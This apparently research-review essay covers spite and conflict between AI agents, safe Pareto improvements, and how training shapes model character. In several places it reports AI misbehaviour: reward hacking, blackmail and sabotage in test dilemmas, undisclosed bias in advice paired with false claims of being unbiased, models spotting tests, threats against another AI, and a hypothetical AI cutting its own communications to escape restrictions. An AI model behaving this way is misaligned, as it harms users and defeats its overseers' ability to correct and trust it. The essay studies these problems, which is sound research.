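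Experiments listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* catalogue show that narrow training can change a model's behavior well beyond the trained task. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, and their answers were misaligned in up to half of cases. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So the code alone didn't cause the misalignment, which fits the idea that the models had learned something about the character of whoever would write it.

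Less obviously harmful data can have similar effects. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than a thousand examples of responses that gamed the scoring of harmless tasks, such as writing poems. After this training, GPT-4.1 encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another experiment, training the same model on unpopular tastes in music and architecture led it to give misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time.

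These experiments trained models to imitate examples, and reinforcement learning may have different effects. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on programming tasks whose scoring they could cheat. Both learned to cheat reliably but did not develop the extreme misalignment seen elsewhere. A competitive or badly scored environment therefore does not necessarily produce a malicious model.

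**Measuring spite.** Malicious advice is also weak evidence of how a model would treat an opponent in a negotiation. A game in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) gives better evidence. A model and its partner each start with 100 points, and the model gives away 50 but receives nothing. It can then give up 6 points to remove 30 of its partner's. There are no later rounds, so a selfish agent would keep its points, while an agent with α above 0.2 would give up the 6.

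An agent might also give up some of its own payoff to harm a partner out of a sense of fairness. *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that language models put emotion before their own payoff when enforcing fairness. A tester could distinguish fairness from spite by offering the same choice after the partner had been generous. An agent that still gave up payoff to harm the partner would be showing general spite.

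Asking models about their motives is less reliable than observing choices in which they must give something up to act on a motive. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared people's ratings of four motives with those of Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, each simulating 200 respondents per condition. A model that understates malice when it answers for people may also do so when it describes itself.

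Training against other agents can make language models less cooperative without necessarily making them spiteful. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning turned initially cooperative models into opportunists that could exploit even advanced commercial models. The paper also adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an opponent learns, to train agents to cooperate without being easy to exploit.

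### Removing these traits, and whether the change lasts

The most direct remedy for the vault contest is to reward each system for its own score. The Center on Long-Term Risk also suggests giving agents some reward for benefiting others, searching for situations that provoke spite, and filtering vengeful examples out of human data. But agents sometimes need to punish others for deterrence, so a developer who penalises every act of retaliation may get an agent that anyone can exploit.

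If developers can't remove the harmful examples, they can try *inoculation prompting*. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they leave it out when the model is in use. Because the instruction already prompts the behaviour, training is less likely to change the model's general character. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples written in Spanish and in capital letters, with instructions that asked for Spanish. Without the instruction, the model used capitals but still answered in English. The method also reduced the broad misalignment caused by narrow training.

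A developer might similarly tell systems in a contest that their only aim in it is to beat the opponent. But instructions that resemble the one used in training can bring the unwanted trait back, and a principal who wanted a ruthless negotiator might write such an instruction. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a later version of the technique reduces this problem by training on some safe examples under varied, ordinary prompts. Safe examples equal to 5 per cent of the data were enough if developers repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training.

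**Teaching a better character.** Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether good behaviour spreads as misbehaviour does. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas, and then compared several kinds of further training:

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
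| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of the reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked with very little data, even though the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma. It also produced better results on a separate, broader audit than training on the test-like cases. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

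Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when a test gave the AI a different name, which suggests that its training had improved the character called Claude more than the model as a whole. A company that deploys the model as a negotiator under its own brand name might therefore lose some of the benefit of that training.

Evidence is mixed on whether trained preferences persist through later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's values, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on documents about Claude's values survived later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But for *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on the same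 number about AIs behaving badly. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, the two copies did about equally well on most tests that differed from the documents.

The two results are compatible because the training differed. Anthropic's documents described one character in depth, while OpenAI's told of many fictional AIs, and Anthropic's later training also rewarded good behaviour. Training in competitive environments would be a harder test than either study, because the later rewards could favour spite. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it. Character training is therefore a poor substitute for changing the competitive environments themselves.

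Rewarding good behaviour during reinforcement learning itself may work better. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues devoted 5 per cent of the training data to conversations on many subjects, in which they rewarded traits such as honesty and fairness. The resulting model beat a comparison model on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and its scores across all 53 were 9.1 percentage points higher on average. When the conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects. When the researchers used the original conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, the model showed no significant gains on any of the ten evaluations they compared.

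The improved model was also less affected by later harmful training. After training on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that any long period of reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect. Their evaluations cover subjects such as deception, cheating and health rather than disputes with a rival, so the results are only indirect evidence about spite.

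Stronger training might eventually override these improvements. *A case for model persona research* concedes that some traits may be so useful that powerful optimisation produces them whatever persona a model starts with. Visible spite could be one such trait, since it moved the settlement between A and B from 60 to 65.

That advantage gives A's principal a reason to keep the spite. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises that a less spiteful agent might receive worse offers, but expects the effect to be small, because rivals often can't see an agent's preferences or have already committed. If B can't see A's spite, the spite doesn't help A and makes fights more likely, so A's principal should want to remove it. If B can see it, B's principal has the same reason to make its own agent spiteful. If both agents are equally spiteful, the midpoint returns to 60, but the range is much narrower.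 Both principals would then do better to remove the spite together, provided each could verify that the other had done so.

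## Whether alignment or later AI research would prevent the conflict anyway

An aligned agent could avoid many of these disputes by asking its principal before doing anything irreversible. In the earlier clash, A's agent committed to demanding 70 units because it saw a one-in-four chance that B would settle for 30. That demand was worth 51.25 units on average, compared with a certain 50 from the lower demand. If the agent had first explained that the higher demand would probably lead to a fight, its principal might well have told it to take the 50.

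Clifton and colleagues agree that an aligned AI should check what its overseers want whenever it can, especially before starting a destructive conflict. In their analysis, aligned agents get into unendorsed conflict only if an agent lacks some cooperative capability or misunderstands its principal's preferences, and consulting the principal fails to fix the problem. A conflict counts as endorsed if the principal would have endorsed it when deploying the agent, so approval during a crisis doesn't settle the question.

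### When asking fails

Sometimes an agent's principals can't give it instructions in time. An earlier attack may have killed them or cut them off while the agent still controls weapons, or they may be too slow. If B's agent issues an ultimatum with a ten-minute deadline and A's principal is a cabinet that needs two hours to meet, A's agent has to respond before it gets any instructions.

An agent may also make too many decisions to ask about them all. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies when an agent should act and when it should ask, discusses "passive" loss of control, where people lose control although no AI is trying to take it from them. They may trust the agent more than it deserves, or its decisions may become too numerous or complex to oversee. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 commitments a day and its principal can review 20. The agent has to choose which 1 per cent to submit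 for review, and it could easily leave out a promise that looks routine but will later clash with a rival's.

An agent may not ask its principal at all if it is wrongly confident that it knows what the principal wants. Clifton and colleagues distinguish preferences about outcomes, such as how bad a particular war would be, from preferences about how to think through a hard bargaining problem. A's agent may know that its principal prefers 60 units to a fight, but not whether the principal would want it to bind itself before seeing B's demand. Few principals have had to form a view on that, so their past instructions are a poor guide.

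Even a principal who answers quickly can be wrong if AI advice has already distorted their judgement. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a paper to which the Center on Long-Term Risk contributed, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models' values affect the information they give. When a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't disclose the influence. On an estimation task, Claude models falsely claimed in their reasoning to be unbiased, while Qwen models explained how their values affected their answers.

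These tests didn't involve military advice, where a similar bias could be disastrous. If an adviser puts A's chance of winning at 0.8 instead of 0.6, a fight looks worth 65 units instead of 45, and a principal who believes this will turn down a 60–40 split.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a related danger when several AGIs obey different people. The first group to have an AGI might use it to sabotage rival projects, and the attempt could escalate to nuclear war. The remedy is political if the leaders understand and accept that risk, but if they accept it because of biased advice, the war is unendorsed even though they gave the order.

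Principals may also prevent consultation on purpose, using delegation as a commitment. In the game where each side demands 40 or 60 units, suppose A's agent calls its principal whenever the demands clash. B then has a reason to demand 60, because A's principal will tell the agent to accept 40. A's principal can remove that reason by announcing that the agent will never call. But B's principal can do the same, and if both agents demand 60, both sides get nothing. DiGiovanni similarly argues that an AI may prefer a commitment it can't withdraw if it expects rivals to demand more from an AI that would back down on discovering a clash.

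This problem is harder to fix than a slow cabinet or a careless agent, because an agent that stops to consult its principal can put that principal at a disadvantage. Telling every agent to consult its principal works best when rivals do the same and each side can verify that the other does.

### A consultation that ends in war

An agent's design can also make fighting its best option by the time it has to choose. In the earlier first-strike example, A wins with probability 0.8 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does. Suppose both agents are aligned, but for security their developers let no outsider inspect them and let each principal change its agent's instructions at any time. Both precautions are sensible, but together they mean that neither agent can prove it will keep a promise.

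| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A strikes first | 65 | 5 |
| B strikes first | 25 | 45 |
| Both keep to a 60–40 split | 60 | 40 |

In a crisis, A's agent sees an opening to strike and asks its principal what to do. The agent accurately reports that a strike is worth 65 units and that the split is worth 60 if both sides keep to it. It adds that B would gain 5 units by breaking the split if B got an opening. The principal orders the strike. The war destroys 30 units even though the agent was honest, asked first and followed its instructions.

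The mistake came before the crisis, when neither side knew who would get the first opening. If each was equally likely to get it, war was worth an average of 45 units to A and 25 to B, so both would have preferred a binding 60–40 split. If the agents had been able to make conditional commitments, each could have bound itself not to strike as long as the other was similarly bound. Once A has its opening, it no longer wants that agreement, because striking is worth 65 to it and the split only 60, so adding the ability to make such commitments then would be too late.

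If such a crisis has a 1-in-50 chance of happening, the capability is worth 15/50, or 0.3 units, to each principal in advance. That is enough to justify a cheap feature, but neither principal benefits unless both agents have it, so a developer who thinks only about its own product could easily leave it out.

A competent aligned AI might have recommended the feature when the developers were designing the agent, if such an AI already existed and was good at foreseeing bargaining problems. But developers will have only weaker systems to help them design the first agents with these powers. Alignment is therefore not enough without good advice that comes early enough to affect irreversible decisions.

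### Lock-out

DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default, but isn't certain enough to rely on it. It is unclear whether ordinary progress in capabilities will produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and early AIs or the people in charge of them could remove the option to use SPIs by mistake. The April 2026 agenda calls this loss of the option *lock-out* and describes two forms.

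In *incentive lock-out*, the agents could still carry out an SPI, but at least one of them no longer has a reason to agree to it. Suppose A's principal fixes A's demands this year and gives A a surrogate goal next year. B may suspect that the principal demanded more because it expected the surrogate goal to protect it from threats, and so refuse to redirect its threats to that goal.

In *implementation lock-out*, an agent loses the ability to use an SPI. In DiGiovanni's example, developers who have never thought about surrogate goals try to prevent misalignment by forbidding their AI to change its values without human approval. A war between AIs then kills everyone who could approve a change. If another AI later threatens something the surviving AI values, that AI can't adopt a surrogate goal to redirect the threat. DiGiovanni suggests allowing an AI to adopt a surrogate goal without approval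 when it cannot reach any humans.

DiGiovanni thinks the exception would add very little risk of misalignment, which seems optimistic. The AI would have to judge whether the new goal was really a surrogate and whether anyone could still be reached. A misaligned AI could falsely claim that the goal was a surrogate, and could cut its own communications so that no one could be reached. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud when acting as autonomous agents in high-stakes test scenarios. Those failures differ from abusing an exception about goals, but they are a good reason not to let a model decide when its restrictions apply.

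The trade-off depends on very small probabilities. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the exception would prevent a catastrophic conflict, and that abuse of the exception would be equally bad. The exception is worth having only if the chance of abuse is below 1 in 10,000, which is far too low for present tests to establish. If the conflict would be ten times as bad as the abuse, the threshold rises to 1 in 1,000. People who worry most about outcomes worse than extinction will therefore find the exception more attractive than people who worry mainly about losing control of AI.

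The exception may also take effect too late. DiGiovanni thinks an AI might have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes certain kinds of commitments, but the exception applies only when no humans are left to ask, and by then the AI may already have made them. It would be safer for developers to approve one specific surrogate goal before deployment. Alternatively, they could leave the AI's goals alone and add software, like the three-step method tested on language models, that makes it respond to surrogate threats as it would to real ones. Either approach would take more work than adding a clause to a policy, but the ban could stay in force without exceptions.

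DiGiovanni plans to collect more scenarios like this one and, if possible, turn them into a checklist of simple warning signs for AIs and the people overseeing them. The checklist would help little if most lock-out came from commitment races, which are hard to influence. It would also be unnecessary if most mistakes came from ignorance of SPIs, since developers could correct this by putting good explanations in the training data.

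### Testing models for hasty commitments

The agenda also proposes tests of how current models handle these decisions. Some would check whether a model makes or recommends commitments that could rule out an SPI, including when a user asks for them, and whether it fails to suggest an SPI that would clearly help. Others would look for errors of reasoning:

- **Comprehension:** the model reads a definition of SPIs and still gives wrong answers about what counts as one.
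- **Incentives:** it rejects an SPI because it has misunderstood what the other side would gain or lose.
- **Overconfidence:** it treats a question that experts dispute as settled.
- **Lack of deliberation:** it commits without investigating alternatives, although it has the time and tools to do so.

The test of deliberation is most relevant to the objection about asking first. A tester could let a model choose between immediately locking its successor into demanding 60 per cent and spending an hour finding out whether the rival would accept a simulated war. Committing at once is clearly a mistake if waiting does no harm, but the right choice is much less obvious if the rival will exploit any delay.

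DiGiovanni wants to start by testing models in conversations, then test agents that negotiate through subagents, and then use more elaborate simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy. The tests concentrate on unambiguous errors because broader changes to how models bargain could backfire. For example, a model that learned to postpone every commitment might also postpone a surrogate goal that it needed to adopt first.

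In mid-2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that it had posted a brief account of its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely lock out SPIs. The update gives no failure rates, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. A separate guide by DiGiovanni covers the workflow, the next steps and what should count as a clear failure. DiGiovanni has also written plans for 2027, which may change in response to experts, according to the Center's catalogue.

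Passing such tests might be weak evidence that a model would behave well in a real crisis. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, a series from an organisation that evaluates AI models, Girit, Hariharan and Shor compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that recognises a staged ultimatum may be more cautious than it would be in a real crisis. A clear failure is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, though a model might also fail because it thinks the scenario is fake and takes it less seriously.

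A related test from August 2026, *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, looks at threats between AIs. A model has to get work out of another AI, Atlas, which always politely refuses. The model can send another message, report that the task is complete or admit that it has failed. The test grades the model's pressure on a nine-step scale, from rephrasing the request to threatening Atlas's existence. The instructions don't tell the model to apply pressure, so any escalation is its own choice. The first six models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. Because Atlas always refuses, the test can show how readily a model makes threats, but not how it would handle a rival that had bound itself to a demand.

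### Leaving the research to AI

Even if early agents bargain badly, people might not need to solve the problem themselves, because AI systems could do the research. Clifton and colleagues accept that capable, aligned assistants could probably research conflict far faster than people can now, and conclude that people should give low priority to questions they can safely leave to those assistants.

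Even if AI could later do this research much faster, doing it now is useful if it can inform a decision that has to be made before then. Suppose a question would take a researcher two years today and an AI two weeks in 2029. If a developer has to decide in 2028 whether its agents may make irrevocable commitments, the AI's answer would come a year too late. But the researcher's two years would achieve almost nothing if the answer only matters from 2030, because the AI could provide it in time.

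Waiting for AI systems to help with this research may also fail, because they could become misaligned beyond correction before they can contribute much. People would then have to rely on whatever they had already done, such as removing the training pressures that favour spite.

Progress in AI research doesn't guarantee equal progress on bargaining theory. Researchers can run an experiment to test an AI's proposal for a better way to train a model, but they can't test an argument about what rival agents will believe in the same way. DiGiovanni identifies two likely obstacles to delegating research on SPIs to AIs: it is hard to tell which tasks AIs can do reliably when people can't check the answers quickly, and the field has little specialised data and infrastructure.

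Mathematics is the part of this work that people can delegate most easily. In a 2026 note, David Demitri Africa tentatively estimated that AI might automate well-defined mathematical and theoretical work 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. By the end of that year, AI systems had proved major open conjectures, and Duclaux and colleagues had used Claude to write most of their formal proofs about program games. People have little reason to spend years on a proof that a computer can find and check.

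But a correct proof can rest on a bad assumption. A proof checker would have accepted the renegotiation theorem, for instance, despite Finnveden's objection to its assumptions about opponents. Someone still has to judge whether the assumptions describe real agents, and DiGiovanni expects plausible but subtly mistaken arguments to be a problem there.

DiGiovanni's informal impression in April 2026 was that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, though they helped with some tasks. Stronger models have appeared since. In mid-2026 the Center was still building a benchmark to measure this ability properly. The planned tasks include separating good objections from superficial ones, finding errors in claims about SPIs, and reproducing the Center's unpublished results, which a model can't have learned in training. The Center intends to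 keep the benchmark private for now, partly because training on it could advance general reasoning abilities that also have harmful uses.

A superintelligence would presumably not need people's help with the mathematics of bargaining, but it might still start from attitudes that mathematics can't correct. DiGiovanni's example is attitudes to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. An agent that thinks it should ignore information that weakens its bargaining position can reason flawlessly from that principle and never find a mistake to fix. Its attitude may depend on how earlier people and AIs thought about the question, even if nobody deliberately locked it in.

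An assistant's own interests could also affect its research. DiGiovanni is less worried about sabotage here than in other safety work, because an SPI makes every party better off and a misaligned AI has no clear reason to prevent one. This is reasonable when the choice is between an SPI and none. But parties can disagree about which SPI to use, so a misaligned assistant could steer research towards one that favours systems like itself. The kind of undisclosed bias reported in *Value Leakage* would be hard to spot in a field where people already struggle to check arguments.

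### What to do now and what to leave

Clifton and colleagues would give priority to working out how people can use aligned assistants to avoid conflict. This includes protecting discussions about bargaining from corruption by the AIs that take part in them. Their proposed manual for overseers might even tell AIs not to engage in some kinds of reasoning at all, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences. Judged by which decisions could soon become irreversible, the main tasks divide roughly as follows:

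| Task | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who may authorise irrevocable commitments, and what agents do when they can't reach anyone | Before deployment | The agent may have to act before anyone can correct the policy |
| Find out whether surrogate goals must come before other commitments | Soon | If they must, waiting for the answer could itself cause lock-out |
| Give agents a way to make promises that rivals can verify | Before a crisis | The side with an advantage may no longer want an agreement |
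| Test models for hasty commitments | With each new generation | Results for old models go out of date quickly |
| Study how attitudes to decision theory affect incentives to use SPIs | Mostly later | DiGiovanni considers it less urgent or tractable, though early attitudes may persist |
| Extend theorems and search for new bargaining procedures | Mostly later | AI can do much of the mathematics, and few early decisions depend on it |

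The urgent tasks are mostly modest. Developers don't have to know the best bargaining procedure to avoid ruling it out, and DiGiovanni plans to ask AI companies to preserve the option only where doing so takes little effort. At a workshop in February 2026, outside participants advised the Center to clarify the basic concepts and look for clear failures in models before asking for more.

Very few people are working on even these tasks. Of the eight fellows in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 summer programme, six worked on the personas of language models and one on SPIs. In August the Center ran a four-week online course on SPIs, partly to find researchers it could hire.
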